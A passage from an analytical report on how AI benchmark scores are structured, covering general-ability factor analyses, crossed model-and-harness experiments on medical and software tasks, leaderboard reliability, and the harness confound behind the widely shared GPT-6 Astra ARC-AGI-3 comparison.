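| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
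| VPCT | Predicting motion in pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

A model with a high value is better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general capability would suggest. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness". The five lowest were all OpenAI models, including both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini, which shows that Claudiness doesn't measure overall capability.

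Claudiness might reflect persistence, tool fluency, a personality that suits agent work, practice on similar tasks, or weaker vision. PCA can't distinguish these because every benchmark at the agentic end requires several of them. The analysis also filled gaps in the table with estimates from the five most similar models, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they are.

### A deep ability or separate ones

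Burnham describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes separate work. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work to improve each ability.

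AI has seemed to fit both views at different times. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, which fits the contingent view. Early large language models learned to continue ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks, which fits the deep view.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) proposes a reason to expect a single general factor. Today's language models all begin by learning to predict internet text, and the skill they gain from this may outweigh everything else. The paper checks the idea on five subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. This is a rather easy test, because five sets of multiple-choice questions have much more in common than an exam and a week of programming do.

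Burnham thinks that Claudiness slightly favours the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though even that data might improve performance on other tasks. He suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual for a model.

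The answer affects forecasts, because in a contingent world developers have to pay for each improvement separately, and progress depends on their continuing to do so. It also affects Goedecke's suggestion that greater persistence explains the progress of late 2025. In a contingent world, a developer could train persistence without improving reasoning, whereas in a fully deep world the two would improve together.

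### Why correlation can't settle it

Epoch AI calculated how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a mathematics test predicts the ranking on a coding test nearly as well as another coding test does.

This looks like good evidence for a single ability, but release dates could produce much the same result. Suppose reasoning and persistence are separate traits, and developers improve both every year. A model's level on each is the sum of a part that depends on its release date, with a variance of 4, and a part peculiar to that trait, with a variance of 1. The total variance of each trait is 5, and they share 4, so:

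correlation = 4 / 5 = 0.8

Among models released on the same day, the correlation between the two traits is zero. With ten such traits, the first principal component would capture 82% of the variation, even though no single ability connects them.

Epoch AI similarly warns that a benchmark with results for models from 2019 to 2025 will correlate with almost any other benchmark, because the new models are much better than the old ones at everything. The correlations can be weaker when a benchmark covers only a year of releases.

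Controlling for date doesn't settle the question either. If there were one general ability and it rose steadily over time, subtracting the trend would remove the ability as well. A correlation that remains is also ambiguous, because on any given date some developers have more money and computing power than others and can improve many separate traits at once.

The tests can create a general factor too. Suppose four agent tests require different skills, but all require persistence. If persistence contributes a variance of 4 to each score and the separate skill contributes 1, the tests will again correlate at 0.8, and the first component will capture 85% of the variation. Someone who looked only at the scores could easily mistake that component for intelligence. The same would happen if every test depended on remembering earlier steps. This is a version of Thomson's objection to Spearman.

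An experimenter could check whether a general factor reflects reasoning or persistence by varying how much persistence the tests need. If scores on four tests correlate when the tasks take 500 steps, but the correlations mostly disappear when the tasks take five, reasoning is unlikely to explain them.

### What survives adjustment for date and size

Several studies have looked for a general factor since Burnham's analysis, and two of them adjusted for release date.

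Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though fewer than half of the model-benchmark pairs had scores. The main analysis uses five benchmarks and 19 models that have scores on all five. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard that runs every model with the same harness. The leaderboard had complete results on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning effort.

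| Study | Rows and benchmarks | Share of the first dimension | Share after removing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | Not tested |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because Zhu's are shares of the variation that benchmarks have in common and the others are shares of all the variation. But a large first dimension remained in both studies that removed the effect of date, so progress over time explains some, but not most, of the agreement between benchmarks. Some of the remaining agreement in Zhu's data may come from reasoning effort, since running the same model at low and high effort can move many scores together.

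Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. It accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released over the next six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising in different directions. But with so few models, chance could explain much of it, and correlations also tend to shrink when models are closer in overall ability. Parallel analysis did not confirm a second factor in any period.

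Some of Krakauer's evidence for specialisation is weaker than it looks. Once the general factor is subtracted, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer concludes that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But with five benchmarks that have nearly equal weights, the subtraction itself produces an average of about −0.25, because a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. The remaining positive correlations, between competition mathematics and hard science questions and between school arithmetic and writing short programs, are more interesting.

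Krakauer's discussion suggests that models now leave more of their work to tools. The five benchmarks can't test this, because models take them without tools.

Model size may also explain why scores rise together. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied public models, whose parameter counts are usually known, and argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. According to Zhu, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between Kearns's tests from 0.64 to 0.48. In Kearns's alternative statistical model, size influences several abilities, which then influence the scores. This model was better at predicting results on unseen tests than an earlier method that uses PCA to extract abilities from benchmark scores.

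### Whether agent tests form a group of their own

Four of the 12 benchmarks in Zhu's study imitate paid professional work or work with tools, including Terminal-Bench and GDPval, a set of professional tasks. If such work depends on traits that exam questions don't measure, such as persistence or skill with tools, these four might form a factor of their own.

They didn't. After the adjustment for date, parallel analysis found no separate factor for them, which suggests that general capability covers them well enough.

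Zhu then predicted scores on each benchmark from the other 11, and the predictions were better with three factors than with one general factor. On the four work benchmarks, using three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037, on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. It also improved predictions for the exam-style benchmarks, so the extra information wasn't specific to work. The advantage was small, and it reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees. Zhu's advance plan didn't specify which kind of method to rely on.

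Together, the results suggest that benchmarks measure more than one thing, but these things don't correspond neatly to exams and agent work. Zhu also notes that hiding all four work benchmarks at once would be a harder test. When Zhu predicted Terminal-Bench, the other three were still available, so any persistence that all four required could have helped the prediction.

*PACE* (2026) starts from the idea that cheaper tests can predict agent scores, because agents draw on skills such as planning and writing code that ordinary tests already measure. Even very accurate predictions wouldn't show that persistence is unimportant. If developers who train good reasoners also train persistent ones, these tests could predict agent scores even if persistence mattered a great deal.

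Tests of how models behave give less support for a single general factor than tests of whether they succeed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted badly, while three explained 77%. How strictly models refused requests was almost unrelated to a second factor that included truthfulness. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on tests of agents' safety and found a median correlation of only 0.22, with no common factor that passed parallel analysis. So these statistical methods don't find one dominant factor in every set of AI scores, and at least some parts of personality vary separately.

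### Models with several abilities

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify several possible structures in advance and test which fits best. They had results for more than 4,000 public models on six benchmarks. They preferred a structure with one general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark:

P(correct) = σ(a₀θ₀ + a₁θ₁ − b)

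Here θ₀ is the model's general ability, θ₁ is its extra ability on that benchmark, and b is the question's difficulty. The two *a* values set how much each ability matters.

General ability rose reliably with the number of parameters. The extra ability on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, hardly changed with size but rose sharply with instruction training. This is some of the best statistical evidence that a trait can improve separately from general ability. The result also matters for agents, which often fail because they ignore a required format. Instruction training was also associated with lower extra ability on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, but much less consistently.

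Hardy and colleagues found that no structure explained all the relationships between pairs of questions. More flexible structures could fit well even after the researchers shuffled which questions belonged to which benchmark. Many of the 4,000 models were modified copies of a few originals, so they provided much less independent evidence than 4,000 separately developed models would.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) explains a more general approach, which gives each model a score for each of several abilities and each question a weight for each ability. If the abilities are reasoning (R) and persistence (P), performance on a question might depend on 3R + P. But different sets of abilities can fit the same results. If A is R + P and B is R − P, then 3R + P equals 2A + B, so a statistician who used A and B would predict every result equally well without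 having measured either reasoning or persistence. For this reason, *SkillEval* (2026) criticises such statistical models as hard to interpret and lacking a unique solution.

Researchers met this problem when they extended the ECI to four abilities and included human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. One number couldn't describe both people and models, because most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and very badly on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. With only 6% of the table of scores filled, repeated runs of the software produced different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore had to assume that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones.

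The runs then yielded the same four abilities, which the researchers called fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy" question answering. In late August 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models were probably ahead of every human group on science but behind human experts on fluid intelligence. On agentic capabilities they were about level with a skilled generalist. The comparisons with people are uncertain because four of the ten runs placed some human groups quite differently.

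Adding people helped because their strengths are distributed differently from those of AI models. But the agentic dimension is still a mixture, probably of persistence, memory, tool fluency and planning, because the tests that define it best involve long tasks.

The formula also lets a strength make up for a weakness, so a model that reasons very well but always stops after two steps could still get a high predicted score on a long task. Multiplying separate probabilities, as in the formula for quitting and slipping, would be more realistic because a model would need enough of every ability to score well. The researchers tried a version of this, but the software didn't converge on a solution.

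### Rating what each question demands

Factor analysis can't detect an ability that all the models have or all of them lack, because it works from differences between models. *A Definition of AGI* gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new memories. In a group of models like these, long-term memory would never appear as a factor, however important it was.

The ADeLe Team, arguing for its own method, ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels), says it is inconsistent to claim that models have only one to three abilities when their strengths and weaknesses are so uneven. The two claims are compatible if models are uneven in the same way, but that possibility is a good reason not to treat the number of factors as the number of abilities.

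ADeLe starts from the test questions rather than the scores. The team chose 18 scales in advance, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of several subjects. Written guidelines define the levels of each scale, and every question is rated on how much of each ability it requires. A question about a rare chemical might rate high for scientific knowledge and low for reasoning, while a logic puzzle about coloured hats would be the reverse.

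The team then gives the questions to a model and plots its success against the level of demand. If a model usually succeeds on reasoning questions up to level 4 and usually fails above it, its reasoning is at about level 4. Unlike an ECI value, this level doesn't depend on which other models took the test. It also gives a more useful answer to whether AI can reason, because it shows how demanding the reasoning can get before a given model usually fails.

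The team used these ratings to predict whether 15 models would answer particular questions correctly. For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on tasks the predictor had never seen. Guessing would give 0.5. The lowest AUROC for any model on unfamiliar tasks was 0.73. This is good evidence that the ratings capture some of what makes questions hard.

The ratings can also show that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. The team compared what 14 benchmarks were said to measure with what their questions required, and found no overlap for nine of them. A test of reasoning about time, for example, may mostly require knowledge of history.

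ADeLe uses scales chosen in advance, so it can't detect an ability that isn't on its list. Harder questions also tend to demand more of several abilities at once, which makes it difficult to tell which one caused a failure. Separating the abilities requires questions that are high on one scale and low on the others.

### The missing scales for agents

None of ADeLe's 18 scales measures persistence or tool fluency. The closest is Volume, which rates how long a task would take a person. The ADeLe team found that Volume predicted success very well, shortly before METR published a similar idea. But Volume only describes the task's length and doesn't explain why a model fails. The team says the first version of ADeLe dates from early 2025 and asks for help with new versions for more powerful models and agents, including profiles of propensities.

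Other lists come closer to what agents need, but they don't grade how much of each ability a task demands. *PACE* sorts benchmarks into 11 categories, including tool calling, error recovery and planning. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) gathers benchmarks that try to isolate tool use, memory and other parts of agents' work. A model's score on one of these benchmarks doesn't show whether its persistence would be enough for a different job. The propensity battery by Romero and colleagues does have graded questions on conscientiousness, but it hasn't yet been tried on models.

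A scale for tool fluency could keep the underlying problem the same while moving from tools that almost every model has been trained to use, to renamed commands, and finally to tools with unfamiliar rules. A scale for persistence could start from Cai and colleagues' search tasks, since finding 100 items in a software project takes longer than finding 10 but each item is about as easy to find. The longer search also requires the agent to remember more of its earlier submissions, so the harness would have to keep a record of them for every model to prevent the scale from partly measuring memory.

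## Experiments that cross models with harnesses

Factor analysis works with scores that already exist, and in most published results the model and the harness change together. An experimenter can separate their effects by running every model under every harness, on the same tasks, several times each. Statisticians call this a crossed design. If two scores share a model or a harness, they differ only because of the other factor or chance.

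### Splitting a score into four parts

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran a large experiment of this kind on medical tasks. They write the average score of one model, under one harness, in one run, as:

y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the average of all the scores in the experiment. The model effect, α, is the model's average score across all harnesses and runs, minus μ. The harness effect, β, is the harness's average score across all models and runs, minus μ. The interaction, γ, is the average score for this pair of model and harness, minus (μ + α + β), and ε is a single run's score minus the pair's average.

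Suppose the overall average is 50, one model usually scores 5 points above that, and one harness usually adds 10. Without an interaction, the pair should average 65. If it averages 72, the interaction is +7, which means the harness helps this model more than it usually helps. A run of this pair that scores 70 has a run-to-run deviation of −2.

To find out how much each part matters, the researchers square the deviations and add them up. With M models, H harnesses and S runs of each pair, the totals are:

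- Model: SS_M = H × S × Σα²
- Harness: SS_H = M × S × Σβ²
- Interaction: SS_MH = S × Σγ²
- Run-to-run: SS_E = Σε²

When every pair has the same number of runs, these four add up exactly to the total variation. Dividing each by the total gives its share.

### Effort and memory in GPT-6 Astra

The same arithmetic works for any two things a tester can vary. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at several levels of reasoning effort, with its Standard harness and with the Provider Adapter, which has better memory. The scores for two effort levels with each harness make a small crossed experiment.

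| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain from better memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Gain from more effort | 27.5 points | 1.9 points | |

Astra gains 63.4 points from the lowest score to the highest. If the tester raises the effort first, effort accounts for 27.5 of these points and memory for 35.9. If the tester improves the memory first, memory accounts for 61.5 and effort for 1.9. Averaging over the two orders gives memory 48.7 points and effort 14.7. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it.

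Turning up the effort adds 27.5 points with the Standard harness and 1.9 with the Provider Adapter. Averaging the two gains to get 14.7 is a fair way to divide credit, but no user of either harness would observe a gain of that size.

Much of the problem comes from the 100% ceiling on scores. The four scores average 73.3%. Maximum effort averages 7.35 points above that, and the Provider Adapter averages 24.35 points above it, so without an interaction the two together would score 105%. Since no system can score above 100%, some interaction was inevitable.

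The results look different if gains are measured as shares of the points still missing. Better memory then removes 95% of the shortfall with no reasoning and 96% at maximum effort, so its benefit barely depends on reasoning effort. Raising effort removes 42% of the shortfall under the Standard harness and 58% under the Provider Adapter, so effort seems to help more when memory is good. But the 58% comes from a 1.9-point difference between single runs, which could easily be chance.

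The split also depends on which settings the tester picks. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% under the Standard harness, which was worse than its score with no effort, and 98.0% under the Provider Adapter. If low effort is the starting point, the same method attributes 58.2 points to memory and 22.9 to effort. No single split is the true one, but memory made the larger difference in all of them in this range. A harder set of games, on which no system came close to 100%, would give a better estimate of how much larger.

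### How much the harness matters

Wang and colleagues tested five models with publicly available weights in five harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and ZeroClaw. Each pairing of model and harness attempted each of 107 tasks three times, for a total of 8,025 runs. The tasks fall into four groups. In the first, the agent chooses medical calculators and fills them in from a patient's record. In the second, it finds one fact in a history of 70 to 100 consultations. In the third, it does longer work with clinical data, such as finding every trial that a patient could join. In the fourth, it completes hospital paperwork in a web browser.

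In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment on software repairs. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 under three harnesses, twice each, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The first harness was minimal. The second added compressed history, a simpler set of tools, clearer error messages and automatic retries. The third also checked the model's work, watched for loops and could return to an earlier state.

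The last row of this table applies the MedicalHarness formulas to the run-by-run scores that Zhang and colleagues published.

| Tasks | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run-to-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical calculation | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Finding facts in long histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Clinical data work | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Browser work | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
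| Average of the four medical groups | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |
| Software repair | 3% | 87% | 9% | 1% |

The two experiments seem to contradict each other. The model mattered far more than the harness in the medical tasks but hardly mattered in the software tasks.

The main reason is that Zhang and colleagues chose three models with almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), because their claim is only about models of similar strength. This left little difference between models to find. Their harnesses, by contrast, ranged from a bare loop to one with many safeguards, so a large harness effect was likely.

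To summarise the result, they calculate the variance of each model's scores across harnesses and the variance of scores across models under each harness. The average of the first is 7.8 times the average of the second. Adding a fourth model that scored 30 points below the average of the other three under every harness would have reduced this ratio to about 0.1, with no change in how the harnesses worked.

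In the medical experiment's tasks with long histories, for example, the ratio was 0.64 across all five models but 1.45 across the three that Wang and colleagues feature in their main results. Leaving out two models therefore changed which factor seemed to matter more.

The choice of harnesses matters in the same way. All five in the medical study were finished products, and METR also found no clear difference when it compared commercial harnesses with its own. Results vary with the kind of task too. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Starace in which scores on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, differed by up to 28 points between harnesses. They also cite one by Vats and Golev on command-line coding, in which harnesses differed greatly in cost but little in accuracy.

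A variance share therefore applies only to the models, harnesses and tasks tested. The harness's 87% share doesn't describe the choice between a strong model and a weak one, but it is very useful to someone choosing between the three leading models in the software experiment. The best harness raised each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points over the minimal one, while the models never differed by more than 5 points under the same harness.

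### What the harness changed

No harness in the medical study was best for every model. In the calculation tasks, three models scored highest with Hermes, one with Claude Code and one with Codex. The best harness was clearly ahead of the second in only two of the 20 combinations of a model and a group of tasks, and in both it was Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the harnesses affected the quality of the answers or only whether a run produced one. They compared the harnesses for each model on the calculation tasks and on the history tasks, making ten comparisons in total. The share of runs that ended with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points. On questions that every harness had answered, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten comparisons.

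This is good evidence that much of the harness effect on these tasks had little to do with reasoning. For example, one model running in ZeroClaw hit its one-hour limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs. However, the questions that every harness answered may have been easier than the rest, and the harnesses might have differed more on harder ones.

The traits are harder to separate in the software experiment, because each harness changed several things at once. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the logs that the second harness helped mainly by restricting what models did, which led to fewer badly formed commands and less repeated exploration. The third caught failed edits and incomplete repairs before the model submitted them. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better memory, simpler tools or automatic checking.

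### Ranking systems and ranking models

Most public leaderboards are far from a crossed design because nobody has paid to run all the combinations. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examined what conclusions such incomplete tables can still support. Its main source, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, has 29,923 runs from 54 models and 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks, but eleven of the harnesses appear on only one benchmark each. The study counts the same network at two levels of reasoning effort as two models, so its model effect includes some of what the Astra example treats separately.

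The study asks whether a ranking would stay the same under new conditions. It measures this with a reliability score between 0 and 1, which for a ranking of models is:

reliability = V / (V + T/t + G/h + E/(t × h))

V is the variance from consistent differences between models. T is the variance that arises because some tasks suit some models better than others, G is the equivalent variance for harnesses, and E is the remaining variance. The number of tasks is t and the number of harnesses is h. Any benefit that a harness gives every model equally doesn't appear, because it leaves their order unchanged.

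Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(t × h) but doesn't change G/h. Suppose G equals V and the leaderboard uses two harnesses. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or about 0.67. With four harnesses, the limit is 0.8. On the real leaderboard, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of any benchmark's model ranking by at most about 0.1. For Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

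The same data ranked whole systems much more reliably than models. Across the benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. A leaderboard can therefore be a reliable guide to which product to buy even when it is a poor guide to which company trained the better model.

The study doesn't show whether models or harnesses vary more overall. Across the nine benchmarks, the estimated standard deviation is 0.78 for models and 0.79 for harnesses, in log-odds. But the 95% interval for harnesses runs from 0.06 to 1.74, so the variation among harnesses could be close to zero or more than twice the estimate for models. Thirteen harnesses, most of them tried on a single benchmark, are too few to settle the question.

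Hardy and colleagues find an 84% probability that changing the harness affects which tasks a system solves more than changing the model does. Systems with different harnesses can have the same average score but solve different tasks, so someone who compares only the averages would conclude that the harness made no difference.

### Four tasks out of fifteen

A harness can also seem to matter when the difference is mostly luck. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that ran the software experiment, tested three models on τ-bench, which simulates customer service and comes with four harnesses. Each system completed this many of the 15 shop-related tasks:

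| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o scored 0.667 with the tool-calling harness and 0.400 with the ReAct harness. The difference is just four tasks, and each system tried each task only once.

GPT-4o's result changed on eight tasks between those two harnesses, six for the worse and two for the better. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time, so this comparison alone doesn't show that ReAct is worse.

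The researchers also reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the tool-calling harness, unchanged, and it completed 13 tasks instead of 11. If two identical runs typically differ by two tasks, four equally good harnesses would typically differ by three or four tasks from best to worst, about as much as these three models' scores did. Reporting the largest gap in a table makes this problem worse, because that gap is more likely to have been widened by chance.

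ReAct was worst for all three models, which is a little more convincing than any single gap in the table because it would happen only about one time in 16 if the harnesses were equal. Zhang and colleagues present their results as estimates and say the noise is about as large as the differences between harnesses.

The shares calculated from the data in this table also depend heavily on whether variation is measured among totals or individual attempts. The harness accounts for 70% of the variation among the 12 totals, compared with 19% for the model. Zhang and colleagues measured the variation among all 180 individual attempts, and found that the harness accounted for 2.9% and the model for 0.8%. Most of the variation among attempts comes from some tasks being harder than others, which averaging hides. The harness share is about 3.7 times the model share in both calculations, so the 70% and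 2.9% figures are consistent, though they could look contradictory if reported in separate articles.

Repeating each run would reduce this noise, but it wouldn't show what happens on new tasks. In the software experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, repeat runs of the same system never differed by more than one point, which is unusually steady. Bjarnason and colleagues found larger differences on the full benchmark. But the runs in Zhang and Xu's experiment all used the same 100 tasks, and another 100 might favour a different model.

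Small score differences can also inflate the number of ranking reversals. The software experiment compared three pairs of models across three pairs of harnesses, and the order reversed in six of the nine comparisons. Two of those reversals occurred because Kimi K2.6 scored 59.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 58.5% under the second harness, a difference of one successful repair with 200 attempts each.

### Separate switches for memory, persistence and tools

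A comparison of whole harnesses can't show which trait made the difference. The study that tested τ-bench includes an extreme example, on a benchmark that some of the study's researchers had built. The agent has to collect trade records from a simulated online service that sometimes fails or sends duplicates. The original harness retried failed requests, went through the pages, removed duplicates and summary rows, and submitted the result. All seven models submitted identical records and got perfect marks for accuracy.

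When the models had to do all of this themselves, four still got perfect marks, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 and two got zero. The first harness had hidden these differences by doing the work for the models. Because the second harness moved five jobs to the models at once, its results don't show what caused the differences.

The transcripts show that GPT-4o began all 30 attempts by requesting page 0, although the pages start at 1. In 14 runs it later tried page 1 and completed the task. In the other 16, it repeated the same request between four and nine times and then submitted nothing useful. The service's error message had suggested retrying, but more persistence of that kind would not have helped. A reader could have taken a score of zero to mean that GPT-4o couldn't clean up the records, but it did so perfectly whenever it got them.

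Wang and colleagues built a harness called MH-Lab with three switches, which correspond roughly to the traits in this report. The first controls whether the harness summarises old history, which affects memory. The second gives the model a plan to update and shows it on every turn, which may help the model persist. The third controls whether the model sees its tools directly or has to search for them. The researchers tested two models, switching off one mechanism at a time. The changes below are in the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

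| Model and tasks | Everything on | No summaries | No plan | Tools behind search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, long histories | 0.88 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| Qwen3.6, browser | 0.44 | −0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, long histories | 0.72 | +0.06 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, browser | 0.18 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.15 |

Summaries were essential for the browser tasks, where the history overflowed without them in 67 of 72 runs with Qwen3.6. The plan mattered only for GPT-OSS-120B in those tasks. Without it, the model typically stopped after 63 turns instead of 176.5 and did not complete any tasks. The search interface caused trouble because a model would find a tool and then call it by name, when the harness required a special command. This failure of tool fluency occurred in 95 of 96 runs with Qwen3.6 in the calculation tasks, and the score alone would not reveal it, because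 the model reached the same score using three times as many tokens.

The last row of the table shows why switching off one mechanism at a time isn't enough. The three losses add up to 0.50, but the full system scored only 0.18. Losing any one mechanism seems to remove nearly the whole score, presumably because a run needs all three to succeed, so dividing the 0.18 among them would make little sense. The figures are also noisy, since 0.18 is only about four of the 24 browser tasks.

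MH-Lab's three mechanisms can each be switched on or off, which gives eight possible settings. MH-Lab tested four of them, one with everything on and three with a single mechanism off. Testing the other four, which have two or all three mechanisms off, would take another 2,568 runs with the same models, tasks and repeats.

One of those missing results is Qwen3.6's score on the long histories with no summaries and the tools hidden. Removing summaries alone lowers its score by 0.12 and hiding the tools alone lowers it by 0.14, so if the losses add up, it should score 0.62 with both changes. It might well do worse, because hiding the tools made it use 2.4 times as many tokens, which fills the history sooner and should make summaries more important.

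Other experiments have similar gaps. Cai and colleagues compared a harness that blocks early stops with one that also tracks progress, but their main comparison did not include a harness that tracks progress without blocking early stops. ARC Prize and OpenAI always turned retained reasoning and compaction on or off together.

MH-Lab's plan switch doesn't test persistence alone either, because a plan that appears on every turn also reminds the model of what it has done. A cleaner experiment would combine ideas from several studies and vary three features of the harness: whether it blocks early stops, whether it keeps a record of progress, and whether it offers familiar tools or equivalent ones with unfamiliar commands. None of these studies tested all eight combinations.

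Running two or more models through all eight settings would also show where the gap between them comes from. Suppose one model leads another by 20 points when both can stop early, have no record and use familiar tools. If blocking early stops, with nothing else changed, cuts the lead to 5 points, most of the lead probably came from persistence. If the lead stays near 20 points in all eight settings, and neither model scores close to 0% or 100%, better reasoning becomes a much more likely explanation.

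## Telling the public what a score means

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a widely shared comparison set its 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 against the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores are accurate, but Astra's harness preserved the model's private reasoning between moves while Sol's discarded it, so the two results differ in both model and harness.

### How the comparison spread

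OpenAI printed the two scores side by side in its launch post. In a footnote, it said that Astra's harness had two settings changed "to better match real-world performance", but it didn't mention that Sol's score came from a harness without those changes. On launch day, a reader on the forum Hacker News quoted a note in which OpenAI estimated that Sol would score about 30% with Astra's harness. By 5 September the post no longer contained that estimate. Another commenter, who said he had co-written OpenAI's July post about the benchmark, agreed that the comparison was not like for like. He said OpenAI had no score for Sol with the newer harness, but he also expected one of roughly 30%.

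ARC Prize published both of Astra's results on launch day. Its announcement on X gave 63% first and then 99% "via a new provider adapter harness" (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*).

The technology news site The Next Web (TNW) reported scores of 99.9% and 7.8% in *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) without mentioning the harness. The article also said that nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's figures, although ARC Prize had published its own tests the day before. Two days later, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the first article had left out the harness and gave the fair comparison, 62.7% against 7.8% with the Standard harness.

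The faulty comparison exaggerated the improvement, but Astra is still much better than Sol at these games. The gap between 7.8% and 99.9% is 92.1 points, and it shrinks to 54.9 when both models use the Standard harness. With the newer harness, the gap is about 70 points if the estimate of 30% for Sol is right.

OpenAI's draft for journalists gave a different score for the same test, 98.6%, which Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* repeated. That figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. OpenAI gives each model's best score at any effort level, so it reported the 99.9% from a run at high effort. With one run at each of six levels, the best score partly reflects luck.

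The caveat can be short. Buntz (2026) fit both results into a 12-word headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explained the memory feature by comparing it to a person remembering what they had just tried.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says any developer can use its features. Both can be right, because anyone building on OpenAI's models can turn the features on, but a rival can't apply them to its own model.

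### Matching the conditions to the purpose

Zhang and colleagues tested three models with each of three harnesses on software repairs. They point out that people use a single agent score to rank models, track the field's progress and decide which agent to deploy. They argue that the score is well defined only for the deployment decision, where the model and harness belong together.

Models should be compared under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues cite scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks. It scored 45.9% with a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models were within 4.9 points of one another under SEAL. Anyone who compared Opus 4.5's Claude Code score with a rival's SEAL score would credit the model with a 9.5-point gain from the harness, nearly twice that range. The 55.4% is still the relevant score for a company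 that plans to use Claude Code.

A forecast about work should be based on the system people will have. For OpenAI's products, that system retains private reasoning. But a forecaster who switches harnesses partway through a trend may mistake the switch for faster progress in models. If Sol would have scored 30% with the newer harness, about 22 points of the jump from 7.8% were possible before Astra existed.

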